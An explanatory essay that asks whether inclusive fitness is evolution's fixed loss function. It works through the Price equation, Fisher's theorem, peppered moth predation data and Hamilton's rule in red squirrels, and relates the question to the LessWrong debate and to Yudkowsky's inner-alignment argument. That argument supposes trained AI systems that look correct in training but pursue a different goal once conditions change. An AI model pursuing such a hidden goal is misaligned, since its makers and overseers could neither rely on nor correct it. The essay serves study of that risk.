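# Inclusive genetic fitness as evolution's loss function: whether the objective stays fixed while environments change

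## What it means to say that evolution has a fixed loss function

People who study artificial intelligence often compare machine learning with evolution by natural selection, which produced intelligent animals without a designer. In the usual comparison, natural selection trained organisms over millions of generations on a single objective, inclusive genetic fitness, much as engineers train a neural network on a formula called a loss function. But environments change, and a trait that helps an animal leave offspring in one place or century can harm its chances in another. Some writers conclude that evolution never had one objective. Others reply that the objective stayed the same while the conditions changed, just as a loss function stays the same when engineers swap the training data. The dispute matters for AI safety because a well-known argument that AI systems will not pursue their training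 objective uses human evolution as its main evidence.

### Gene copies and fitness

A gene often exists in several variants, called alleles. If the carriers of one allele leave more surviving offspring on average than the carriers of the others, that allele makes up a larger share of the next generation. Natural selection is the change in alleles' shares that results from their carriers leaving different numbers of copies. Chance and mutation also change the shares, but biologists count them separately.

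Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or of gene copies, that a carrier leaves in a stated environment. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard bookkeeping for organisms that reproduce without sex. If variant i makes up a share p_i of the population and has fitness w_i, its expected share one generation later is

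p_i × w_i / w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose an allele with a fitness of 1.1 starts at 10 per cent of a population whose other members have a fitness of 1. After one generation it stands at about 10.9 per cent, and after fifty generations at about 93 per cent.

The definition includes the word "expected" because luck affects every individual life. For example, a seed with an excellent genome can land on a rock. The definition includes the environment because the same allele might have a fitness of 1.1 in a wet valley and 0.9 in a dry one. Smith and colleagues describe population-genetic models as assigning fitness to a combination of genotype and environment.

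Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the term more loosely, defining relative fitness as the factor by which a type's frequency actually grows. On that definition, high-fitness types spread in every environment. This is convenient for algebra but useless for prediction, because we have to see the outcome before we know the fitness. A biologist's estimate of an expected count for a stated environment, by contrast, is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

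Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call it the most general version of an individual's fitness. It underlies Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition under which helping relatives can spread even though it reduces the helper's own reproduction.

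### Loss functions, data and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers need training data (examples for the network to work on) and a loss function, which is a formula that scores each output, with lower scores being better. A common loss function for predicting numbers is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer.

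Training then usually proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For each step, engineers usually calculate the best direction from a new small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because the direction varies with the batch.

Selection increases fitness, while training reduces loss. Frank points out that this difference is only a sign convention, since putting a minus sign in front of fitness turns it into a loss.

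### The claim and its rival

The clearest statement of the fixed-loss claim is a reader's comment on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk. Stephen Fowler had argued in a post there, *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, that people should be more careful about using evolution as an analogy for AI development. The reader replied that "Changing environments are like changing the training set for evolution", and that differential reproductive success is "the fixed cost function" ("cost function" is another name for a loss function). In this comparison, a generation is like a training step, and the current environmental conditions are like the batch of data. A species that moves from a cold valley to a warm one therefore gets new data but keeps the same objective.

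Fowler holds the opposing view that evolution's target changes with the state of the world, so evolution has no single objective throughout its history. Kaj Sotala defends this view, arguing that selection can favour a trait at one time and its opposite at another.

Kouvaris and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, treat the environments a lineage has already met as a training set and those it has yet to meet as a test set. They use this parallel to predict when evolution will produce organisms that also do well in new conditions. Their work supports the idea that environments are analogous to data, but whether the score stays constant is a separate question.

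The two camps can agree on every biological fact and still disagree, in large part because they use the word "objective" for different things. In the discussion under Sotala's post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, one commenter wrote that inclusive fitness is not a stable loss function, only shorthand for "whatever traits are increasing their own frequency at the moment". Another asked why that was a problem, since each step of training a neural network only lowers the loss on the current batch.

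### Three things that "objective" can mean

One is the scoring rule, which assigns a score to a single outcome. In symbols, it is ℓ(θ, x), where θ is a model's parameters and x is one example. Squared error on one example is a scoring rule. The biological counterpart is the number of gene copies that one carrier of a genome leaves in one lifetime. A network's output depends on its calculations as well as θ, and a carrier's offspring depend on its body and surroundings as well as its genome, but in both cases the rule gives one number for one outcome.

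Another is the landscape, the average score of every possible parameter setting on one given dataset. For a dataset D,

L_D(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ, x) over all x in D.

In biology the matching quantity is W_e(g), the expected number of copies that a carrier of genome g leaves in environment e. Biologists call W_e a fitness landscape because they picture each possible genome as a point on a map and its fitness as the height of the ground there. The subscripts D and e matter because a new dataset or a new environment generally changes the heights.

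The last is the pursued goal, which is what the evolved or trained thing itself steers towards, if anything. A hungry dog steers towards food. Selection has shaped dandelion seeds just as thoroughly, but they don't steer towards anything. Wild and West call it a very useful approximation to say that natural selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximise their fitness. This description doesn't specify what, if anything, an animal itself pursues.

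Everyday sentences blur these meanings. "Evolution optimised the Arctic hare for fitness" might mean that selection acts on hares according to how many copies of their genes get passed on, or that the hare's genome has high fitness in the Arctic. It could also be misread as saying that hares want descendants.

### One rule, two datasets

A very small model shows how far the scoring rule and the landscape can come apart. The model has one parameter, θ, and its prediction is always θ. The scoring rule is squared error, ℓ(θ, x) = (θ − x)². Dataset A contains the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and dataset B contains 9, 10 and 11, so the spread is the same in both. For any dataset with mean m and variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), a line of algebra gives the landscape:

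L_D(θ) = (θ − m)² + s².

A and B each have a variance of 2/3. The landscape of A is therefore θ² + 2/3, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the landscape of B is (θ − 10)² + 2/3, which is lowest at θ = 10. An equal mixture of the two has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25 2/3, so its landscape is lowest at θ = 5, a value that occurs in neither dataset.

| Value of θ | Average loss on A | Average loss on B | Average loss on the mixture |
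|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 100.67 | 50.67 |
| 5 | 25.67 | 25.67 | 25.67 |
| 10 | 100.67 | 0.67 | 50.67 |

Gradient descent follows the loss landscape determined by the current data. At θ = 4 the slope is 8 on A and −12 on B. If each step is a tenth of the slope, one step on A moves θ down to 3.2, while one step on B moves it up to 5.2. If an engineer trains on A for a long time and then on B, θ will settle near 0 and then move to 10. Someone who watched only θ would conclude that the target had moved, even though the formula in the training code stayed the same throughout.

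The scoring rule can also change while the data stay the same. If we keep the equal mixture of A and B but replace squared error with absolute distance, |θ − x|, the lowest average loss is 5, and every value of θ from 1 to 9 achieves it. Under squared error, only one value of θ was best.

### Whether the rule has to be written down somewhere

The model above has its scoring rule written in a line of code, but nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness. Fowler made this one of the main objections in the LessWrong post, starting from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimisation*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, under which an optimiser must search for things that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

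A commenter replied with an arithmetic example. To approximate 1/√x, a procedure starts with a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y × (1.5 − x × y²/2). With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the guesses run 0.4, 0.472, 0.498, and so on towards 0.5. The procedure reduces the error |x − 1/y²| without ever calculating it, which shows that an update step can serve an objective that appears nowhere in the procedure. Fowler accepted that this part of the definition probably needed changing.

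What remains to be shown is that selection has an update step of the right kind. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives one for a population that reproduces without sex. Let φ be the average genome of a lineage, treated as a list of continuous numbers, V the amount of genetic variation in the lineage, and F_λ(φ) the fitness of genome φ in the environment labelled λ. When the variation is small and roughly bell-shaped, the average genome in the next generation is approximately

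φ + V × (slope of log F_λ at φ).

This is gradient ascent, with variation as the step size. A lineage that starts from a single individual has no variation, so selection does not move its average genome in the first generation. Mutation then adds a little variation for selection to act on, and the steps get longer as variation grows with each generation.

The label λ represents the changing environment. Grimmer's example is a species of bird whose successive generations hatch in a desert, a swamp or a city, and so face snakes, alligators or cars. Each generation climbs its own landscape, and biologists sometimes call the shifting surface a "seascape". If each environment occurs with a stable frequency, the lineage tends to climb the average log fitness across environments, just as stochastic gradient descent tends to lower the average loss across batches. If those frequencies change, the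 old resting point is no longer a resting point.

The two-dataset example fits this scheme exactly if a genome φ leaves copies in proportion to exp(−(φ − x)²), where x is the best trait value for that year. Log fitness is then −(φ − x)², which is squared error with the sign reversed. The lineage evolves towards 0 in years when x is near 0 and towards 10 in years when x is near 10. If both kinds of year are mixed at random over a long period and the lineage changes in small steps, it evolves towards 5.

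Grimmer's derivation is limited as a description of living things because it assumes that a genome's fitness does not depend on which other genomes are common, and it leaves out sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. Frank gives a much broader equation, with natural selection and stochastic gradient descent as special cases. It splits any change in average traits or parameters into four parts: a push towards better performance, a rescaling of that push, a bias such as momentum, and noise. But when deriving the equation, Frank describes it as simply a way of dividing change into parts. It would apply equally well if the push came from a different objective every year, so the shared form does not show whether evolution's objective is fixed.

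### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a long numbered list of reasons to expect this attempt to fail, several of which rest on human evolution. In point 16, he treats inclusive fitness as a "very exact, very simple loss function" and observes that humans do not explicitly pursue it. In point 15, he says that human behaviour stayed in line with that loss function for most of the species' rise, then departed from it during a late burst of technology that included contraception.

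With the supporting remarks in points 21 and 22, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection scored our ancestors on one exact and simple quantity, inclusive fitness. (Scoring rule.)
2. In the environment in which they evolved, our ancestors' drives led to behaviour that scored well. (Landscape: W_e(g), with e as the ancestral environment.)
3. Selection did not, for all that, give people the goal of raising their inclusive fitness. (Pursued goal.)
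4. The environment then changed quickly, and the same drives stopped leading to high scores. (Landscape and pursued goal, with the scoring rule of step 1 still in force.)
5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: both adjust a thing from outside, according to how well its behaviour scores. (Scoring rule and landscape.)
6. Engineers should therefore expect that an AI system with a very low training loss will not go on pursuing that loss function under distribution shift, that is, when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. (All three.)

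Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is whether the loss function and the behaviour it produces match what the makers want, from inner alignment, which is whether the goal the system pursues matches the loss function. Yudkowsky holds that the first solutions a training process finds will appear to behave correctly but have the wrong goal.

In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explains why this should be the normal result rather than an accident of human history. A false belief leads to false predictions, which training can correct. But a wrong goal causes no errors if it recommends the same behaviour as the right goal in every case that comes up. For example, the formulas y = x and y = |x| agree on every positive number, so no dataset of positive numbers can separate them, and a learner that has settled on the wrong one still gets a perfect score. They differ on negative numbers,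 so at x = −3 they give −3 and 3. Yudkowsky also thinks that general problem-solving has a fairly simple core, which training will tend to find, and that having the right goal has no similar core. So when conditions change, abilities should carry over better than goals do.

At step 5, Yudkowsky expects readers to object that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for example because it passes more information to the thing it trains. The essay's reply is that human evolution is the only observed case of such an outer process producing general intelligence, and that it deserves more weight than cases in which none appeared.

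The fixed-loss claim affects steps 1 and 4. If the scoring rule has stayed the same, a couple who choose to have no children today score badly on the same measure that shaped their ancestors. If there was never a single objective, step 1 would have to describe the many traits that selection favoured at different times, and it would be less clear what modern people have departed from.

One commenter on Sotala's post said the argument works whether training has a single goal or a goal that "changes a bunch". In the commenter's view, it needs only abstract drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, which can lead to entirely new behaviour when the world changes. This version drops step 1 and relies only on pursued goals and changing conditions. Sotala replied that it was a different argument from the one in "AGI Ruin", whose wording starts from humans having been optimised for one thing.

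## Peppered moths: the same count of offspring in sooty and clean woods

Britain's peppered moths (*Biston betularia*) were mostly pale before the Industrial Revolution, became mostly dark in polluted areas, and have since become mostly pale again. Sotala's post uses them as an example of selection favouring one trait and then its opposite. The moths rest on trees during the day, when birds hunt them by sight. Speckled pale moths are hard to see on clean bark, and dark ones on sooty bark.

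A single gene controls whether a moth is dark or pale. Each moth has two copies, and one dark allele is enough to make it dark. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) describes a rapid increase in dark moths in the nineteenth century and a rapid fall since 1970, both coinciding with changes in British industry. The DNA around the gene suggests that the dark allele came from a single mutation.

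By the 1990s, many biologists doubted that birds were responsible for the change. In the middle of the century, Bernard Kettlewell and others had shown that birds eat more of the moths that do not match their background. But experimenters often put their moths on tree trunks, where critics thought wild moths seldom rested, and some pinned up dead ones. They also released moths at unnaturally high densities, including moths reared from distant places. Some biologists thought migration or physiological differences explained much of the change, and the writer Judith Hooper suggested that bats might be the predators. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne stopped teaching the case for 14 years, according to The Scientist's *Mighty Moth Man* (2012).

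### Majerus's experiment

From 2002 to 2007, the geneticist Michael Majerus ran a large experiment in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge to answer these criticisms. While climbing the trees to set it up, he recorded where wild moths rested. Of the 135 he found, 52 per cent were on side branches, 35 per cent on trunks and 13 per cent among twigs. Trunks are therefore a normal resting place, though not the main one.

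Each night, Majerus put one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn, noted where the moths had settled, and checked again four hours after sunrise. Peppered moths rarely fly by day unless disturbed, so he counted any missing moth as eaten. Through binoculars, he saw birds of nine species take about a quarter of the missing moths. He kept the density below ten moths per hectare and released dark and pale moths in roughly the proportions that local traps had caught the year before.

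Majerus presented the results in a 2007 talk but died in 2009 without publishing them. Cook and colleagues analysed the figures from his slides, which cover 4,864 moths.

| Year | Dark share of wild moths nearby | Pale moths eaten | Dark moths eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10% | 162 of 706 (22.9%) | 31 of 101 (30.7%) |
| 2003 | 6% | 204 of 731 (27.9%) | 24 of 82 (29.3%) |
| 2004 | 7% | 128 of 751 (17.0%) | 17 of 53 (32.1%) |
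| 2005 | 4% | 166 of 763 (21.8%) | 18 of 58 (31.0%) |
| 2006 | 2% | 145 of 774 (18.7%) | 6 of 34 (17.6%) |
| 2007 | 1% | 158 of 797 (19.8%) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |
| All years | | 963 of 4,522 (21.3%) | 100 of 342 (29.2%) |

Dark moths did worse in five of the six years. Cook and colleagues estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91 per cent of a pale moth's (95 per cent confidence interval: 84 to 97 per cent), after adjusting for yearly differences in how many moths birds ate overall. Wild moths live for several days, so the disadvantage builds up. Over two days, a dark moth's chance of survival falls to about 83 per cent of a pale moth's.

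Cook and colleagues conclude that this is enough to explain the decline of the dark form, which they think implies a disadvantage of 10 to 20 per cent per generation. Near Cambridge the dark share fell faster than that, from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007. Six yearly generations at a 20 per cent disadvantage would have left about 3.5 per cent. The local percentages are rough, though, because Cook and colleagues had to read them off a graph.

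The experiment covers only clean woods. Nobody can repeat the nineteenth-century rise of dark moths, so the evidence that birds caused it comes from the older experiments and from its timing. Majerus also tested Hooper's suggestion by releasing live moths at night. Pipistrelle bats ate 419 of them, with no significant preference for either colour. Coyne resumed teaching the case after the results were published.

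### Sotala's objection

Sotala writes that if we modelled evolution as a mathematical function, it would first select for light moths, then for dark ones, then for light ones again. Biologists might say that the moths' average fitness was rising in each period, but this would mean that the moths were getting darker in one period and lighter in another. On this view, the word "fitness" hides the fact that selection has come to favour a different colour.

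Sotala proposes instead that the trait is the target, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours it. In the post's example, a breeder who likes light moths has 100 moths: 36 with two light alleles, 48 with one light and one dark, and 16 with two dark. The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 mixed and 8 dark ones. If each passes on 100 gene copies, the light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

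Sotala says it would be strange to describe this breeder as optimising for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness figures only measure the light allele's advantage. The equations are the same if birds do the choosing instead. So Sotala thinks it more informative to say that natural selection optimised the moths for dark colour, or for whatever colour fits their environment.

Sotala describes the traits under selection as in an important sense random, because the environment can change at any time. By contrast, an engineer training a network to classify pictures keeps the same criterion throughout. Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things selection favoured rather than fitness, and applies this to contraception.

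*Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that all four measure the intensity of selection. It argues that biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

### How a breeder differs from a bird

The equations are the same whether a breeder or a bird does the selecting, as Sotala says, but the two cases differ when conditions change. If someone painted the breeder's shed black, the breeder would go on choosing light moths, because colour is the criterion and breeding success follows from it. When soot blackened the woods, selection began to favour dark moths, because colour had mattered there only through its effect on survival and reproduction.

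A commenter on the post made a similar point, writing that the traits selection favours are not "drawn from a hat". Light or dark moths become more common when their colour helps them survive and reproduce. The commenter therefore considered reproduction a better candidate for the target than a colour preference that keeps reversing, but agreed that the breeder's goal is naturally described as lightness.

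Counting offspring also leads to better predictions. Someone who knew that selection follows the number of offspring, and that birds find the moths that stand out, could have predicted as soon as the air began to clear that pale moths would regain the advantage. Knowing only that selection had favoured dark moths for a century would have led them to expect this to continue.

Sotala's more general wording, a colour that fits the environment, also describes the same target in sooty and clean woods. "Fits" here has to mean something like "helps its carriers survive and leave offspring", so this wording is close to the claim Sotala argues against.

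The contrast with the picture classifier is misleading because it compares an engineer's scoring rule with a moth's landscape. The engineer scores each answer by whether the label is right, and the biological counterpart is how many gene copies a moth leaves. Darkness is more like a feature that happens to help with the current pictures. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs might learn to rely on colour, and further training on night-time photographs might teach it to rely on outlines instead, with the engineer using the same scoring rule throughout.

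Sotala's conclusion about minds does not depend on this. Selection can depend on how many offspring moths leave without giving them any interest in offspring, or even in camouflage. Majerus found no significant difference in where dark and pale moths rest, so there is no sign that dark moths look for dark bark.

### Two more replies under the post

Another commenter tried to put both views in the same terms. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur if the animals move somewhere warm. But it has also favoured the rule "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" the whole time. In principle, we could write out fitness as an enormous list of what to be in each environment, including "dark if sooty, pale if clean" for the peppered moth. Selection would always favour an organism that followed the list.

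The same commenter pointed out that complicated rules carry a fitness penalty and that unused genes decay. Suppose a moth that matches its surroundings has a fitness of 1.2 and one that does not has a fitness of 1.0. A moth that could change colour to suit its wood, with a penalty of 0.05, would have a fitness of 1.15 everywhere. It would beat the mismatched form in either wood, but lose to plain dark moths during a long sooty period and to plain pale moths during a long clean one. Conditional responses do evolve, but this rule is "favoured all along" only if it carries no penalty or conditions change often.

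The commenter used this to argue that both descriptions can be true at once. In a sooty wood, selecting for fitness is the same process as selecting for dark moths, and there is no separate way to select for fitness "itself". The commenter thought that, in the same way, training an AI system on human values will produce whatever most simply matches those values on the training data, and so did not share Sotala's optimism about AI.

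The other reply was that a training step only lowers the loss on the current batch. In the one-parameter model, θ also reversed between datasets A and B, although the loss function was squared error throughout. Reversals in what selection favours, such as the moths', are therefore compatible with evolution having a single fixed objective, although they are not evidence for one.

### Whether "fitness" is an empty word

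Sotala remarks that whatever we select for ends up with the highest fitness by definition. This resembles an old complaint that evolutionary theory is circular. If "fitter" just means "left more offspring", then saying that dark moths left more offspring because they were fitter explains nothing. Fitness would also hardly count as an objective, because every possible outcome would satisfy it.

The complaint is correct if fitness means the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. *Evolvability* (2024), a paper on the philosophy of fitness, describes the standard answer, which defines fitness as a disposition to leave offspring, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

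In Majerus's 2006 data, birds ate a slightly smaller share of the dark moths than of the pale ones. If fitness meant actual survival, dark moths would have been fitter in 2006 and less fit in 2005 and 2007. If fitness is an expected value, they could have been less fit in all six years, because the 2006 trial included only 34 dark moths, too few to show the odds of survival reliably. Cook and colleagues found that the strength of selection did not vary significantly between years. Their best-fitting model predicts about nine deaths among those 34 moths, and Majerus counted six.

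Biologists can also derive surprising results from expected fitness. Smith and colleagues give the example of a new mutation whose carriers leave, on average, 1 + s offspring in a population where everyone else leaves 1. Its chance of avoiding early extinction is about

2s/σ²,

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. If s is 0.05 and σ² is 1, the chance is about 10 per cent. Mutations with a 5 per cent advantage therefore usually die out, a statement that would contradict itself if fitness meant the number of copies actually left. If σ² is 4, the chance is only 2.5 per cent, even though the expected number of offspring is the same. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single number captures evolutionary success, even in a model as simple as this one.

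The tautology charge therefore fails against fitness as most biologists use the word, which is the expected count W_e(g). It has more force against the claim that the scoring rule never changes. In any wood, it is a matter of arithmetic that an allele's share grows when its carriers leave more copies than their rivals. Engineers can replace squared error with absolute distance, but nothing could replace the count of copies in natural selection, because spreading means leaving more copies. So the scoring rule stays fixed partly by definition. The discoveries are about the landscape, where birds make W higher for pale moths in clean woods and, on the older evidence, for dark moths in sooty ones.

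### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Sotala says that the moths' average fitness rises under selection, falls when pollution changes, and then rises again. Two results from mathematical biology make it possible to separate the rises from the fall.

George Price published the more general one in 1970. Let z be an organism's value for some trait, w the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar over a letter the population average. The change in the average trait over one generation is then

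z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when organisms with a high z tend to leave more offspring. This term is the change that comes from some organisms out-reproducing others. The other term is the change due to offspring being unlike their parents. In that term, Δz is the difference between a parent's z and the average z of its offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

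Suppose that half the moths in a sooty wood are dark, with a fitness of 1.2, and half are pale, with a fitness of 1.0. To keep things simple, let them reproduce without sex and have offspring of their own colour. The average fitness is 1.10. If z is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one, then z̄ is the dark share of the population, and

Cov(w, z) = 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Dividing by 1.10 gives a rise of 0.045, so the dark share goes from 0.5 to 0.545.

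We can also choose fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the covariance term becomes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Each moth's fitness differs from the average by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01, and selection raises average fitness by 0.01/1.10 = 0.009, to 1.109.

This is a simple case of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, restates it for populations whose generations do not overlap:

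change in average fitness due to natural selection = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness.

The word "additive" matters for species that reproduce sexually. Real peppered moths have two copies of each gene, and a second dark allele does not make a dark moth darker. Biologists plot fitness against the number of copies of an allele and fit the best straight line. The additive variance is the part of the variance in fitness that the line accounts for. Because a variance is never negative, selection's contribution to average fitness is never negative.

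### When the air clears

Now suppose the air clears after that one generation and the two fitness values swap. Dark moths, at 0.545 of the population, now have a fitness of 1.0, and pale moths have 1.2. Average fitness falls by 0.018, from 1.109 to 1.091, although no moth has been born or died in the meantime. Over the whole period, it has dropped by 0.009, even though selection raised it during the first generation.

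If the air stays clean for another generation, selection favours pale moths and raises the average by 0.009 again.

| Step | Dark share | Average fitness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in sooty air | 0.500 | 1.100 | |
| Selection in sooty air | 0.545 | 1.109 | +0.009 |
| The air clears | 0.545 | 1.091 | −0.018 |
| Selection in clean air | 0.500 | 1.100 | +0.009 |

The population ends with the same share of dark moths and the same average fitness as at the start. Selection raised average fitness by a total of 0.018, and the change in the air lowered it by the same amount.

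The one-parameter model can be divided in the same way. One step on dataset A moves θ from 4 to 3.2 and lowers the average loss from 16.67 to 10.91. Switching to dataset B then raises the average loss to 46.91 without changing θ. The step still reduced the loss on dataset A, and the loss function is still squared error.

Both 1.109 and 1.091 are expected numbers of offspring per moth, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningful result, unlike subtracting a score for paleness from a score for darkness. This is a good reason to say that the scoring rule stayed the same in both woods, though Sotala could accept every row of the table and still say that "average fitness" means one thing in soot and another in clean air. The split alone doesn't show that the rule stayed the same, because if an engineer changed the loss function between two steps, the average score would also jump, and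 the arithmetic would treat that jump in the same way.

### The dispute over Fisher's theorem

Many mathematicians took Fisher to mean that average fitness always increases, and they showed that this is false. In 1972 Price pointed out that Fisher's theorem was only about the part of the change due to natural selection, and that Fisher had treated changes in the environment separately. On this reading the theorem is true. Yet Price found it disappointing, and the specialists who later accepted the proof did not see much use for it either. Writing about its significance in 2015, Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard were reluctant to accept a measure of the change in average fitness that leaves out some of the forces involved.

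Grafen replies that the theorem leaves out the other forces on purpose, to isolate natural selection from the rest of evolution. In one of Grafen's examples, three genotypes with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population that mates at random. Selection raises average fitness by 0.0114 in the first generation. Mating also pairs the alleles in new combinations, which lowers the average by 0.0041 and leaves a rise of about 0.0074.

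Grafen argues that the loss from mating should not count as selection. If every genotype had the same fitness, there would be no selection, so any sensible measure of selection should be zero. The additive part is always zero in that case, but the effect of new combinations may not be. For example, mating can change a population's average height even when height doesn't affect survival.

Another reason Grafen excludes changes in the environment is that natural selection has no foresight. Dark moths spread in sooty woods because of the birds and the bark at the time, and the Clean Air Acts of a later century could not have affected that. Grafen therefore calls selection "instantaneous".

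Grafen's strongest example is a crowded wood that can support only a fixed number of moths. Each moth in the asexual model must then leave one surviving offspring on average, so average fitness is always 1, however much better camouflaged the moths become. When Grafen adds this limit to the example with three genotypes, selection still contributes a gain of 0.0114 in the first generation and useful alleles spread as fast as before, but crowding cancels the gain. Anyone who looked only at average fitness would see no change and might think selection had stopped.

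Grafen's defence holds for what selection does in a given generation. Price's disappointment is still reasonable for anyone who hoped for a law of long-term progress. The theorem does not limit how much a change of environment can reduce fitness, so it does not guarantee that a species will be any better at leaving offspring after a thousand generations than at the start.

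## Red squirrels and house mice: whose gene copies are counted

The moth calculations counted only a moth's own offspring. But an animal can also add copies of its alleles to the next generation by helping its relatives, who are likely to carry the same alleles. William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to account for this, and it is usually what people mean when they say that evolution has a fixed loss function. The idea works well for red squirrels that adopt orphans, but it fails for a stretch of house mouse DNA that spreads even though it kills many of its carriers' embryos. The quantity that selection always follows must therefore be slightly different.

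### Squirrels that adopt orphans

North American red squirrels live alone and defend their territories all year. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports on a population in Yukon, Canada, where researchers followed 2,230 litters over 19 years. Outside mating and family life, adults rarely touched each other except when one chased another off its territory. This makes the species useful for studying altruism. In a sociable species, a female that raises another's young may gain a helper or a higher rank, which makes it hard to measure how much fitness she loses by adopting.

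Five times in those 19 years, a nursing female raised another female's pup to weaning, and each time the adopter was a relative. In each case two to four nursing females lived close enough to adopt, and only one of them was kin. If the pups had gone to these females at random, the chance of all five going to kin would have been 1 per cent. In another 29 cases a mother died and a nursing female lived nearby, but nobody adopted. Only two of those litters had a nursing relative within reach.

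Gorrell and colleagues then checked whether the benefit of adopting outweighed the cost. Pups in bigger litters are less likely to survive the winter, and the researchers used the long records to estimate a pup's chance of surviving to the next spring for each litter size. The benefit, b, was the orphan's chance of surviving in its new litter. The cost, c, was the expected loss among the female's own pups, multiplied by a half because a mother passes on half of her genes to each pup. Hamilton's rule favours adoption if r × b is greater than c, where r is the female's relatedness to the orphan.

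For example, one adopter already had four pups. The published results imply that a pup's chance of survival was about 0.247 in a litter of four and 0.212 in a litter of five. Adopting reduced the expected number of her own pups that would survive by 4 × 0.035 = 0.14, which gives a c of 0.070. Genetic tests put her relatedness to the orphan at 0.368, so rb was 0.368 × 0.212 = 0.078, slightly more than c.

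| Nursing relative's own pups | Relatedness to orphan | rb − c | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.0441 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0882 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.0079 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.0217 | No |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.0217 | No |

All seven cases agree with the rule, but several hardly test it. Two adopters had just lost their own litters, so c was zero and the rule would have favoured adopting any relative at all. Two others passed by only 0.0002. The female with four pups passes only on the genetic estimate of relatedness, which has a standard error of 0.158. With the family tree's 0.25, rb falls to 0.053 and she fails. The family tree also left out fathers, so for the two females that did not adopt, relatedness to the orphans may have been above 0.125, and at 0.22 the rule would have favoured adoption. The study is good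 evidence that orphans are adopted by kin, but much weaker evidence that squirrels follow the rule's exact threshold.

Nobody knows how a female recognises a related orphan. In earlier experiments, researchers swapped pups between nests, and the foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that females recognise the pup's mother before she dies. If so, a squirrel could follow Hamilton's rule by caring for the pup of a familiar neighbour, without pursuing inclusive fitness as a goal.

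### Deriving Hamilton's rule

The rule follows in a few lines from the Price equation. To keep the algebra short, suppose that each animal has one copy of the gene and passes it on unchanged. Let p be 1 for an animal with a "helping" allele and 0 for one without, and let q be the same for the animal's partner. Helping reduces the helper's own offspring by c and increases the partner's by b, so an animal's fitness is

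w = 1 − c × p + b × q.

Because offspring match their parents, only the covariance term of the Price equation remains. Writing Δp̄ for the change in the allele's share, we get

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) = −c × Var(p) + b × Cov(q, p).

Now define relatedness as r = Cov(q, p)/Var(p). Then

w̄ × Δp̄ = Var(p) × (rb − c).

The variance is positive whenever the population contains both alleles, so the helping allele spreads exactly when rb > c.

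In this setting, r is a helper's chance of having a helper as a partner minus a non-helper's chance of having one. If animals meet at random, r is zero however common the allele is. In ordinary family trees, r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. These fractions are the basis of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

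Suppose that 20 per cent of animals are helpers, with r = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. A helper's partner is also a helper 60 per cent of the time, and a non-helper's partner is a helper 10 per cent of the time. Helpers then have a fitness of 1 − 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.14, and non-helpers have 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.04. The helpers' share rises from 20 to 21.5 per cent. If r is 0.2 instead, helpers have a fitness of 1.044 and non-helpers have 1.064, so the helpers' share falls to 19.7 per cent.

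### Effects on relatives, or relatives' offspring?

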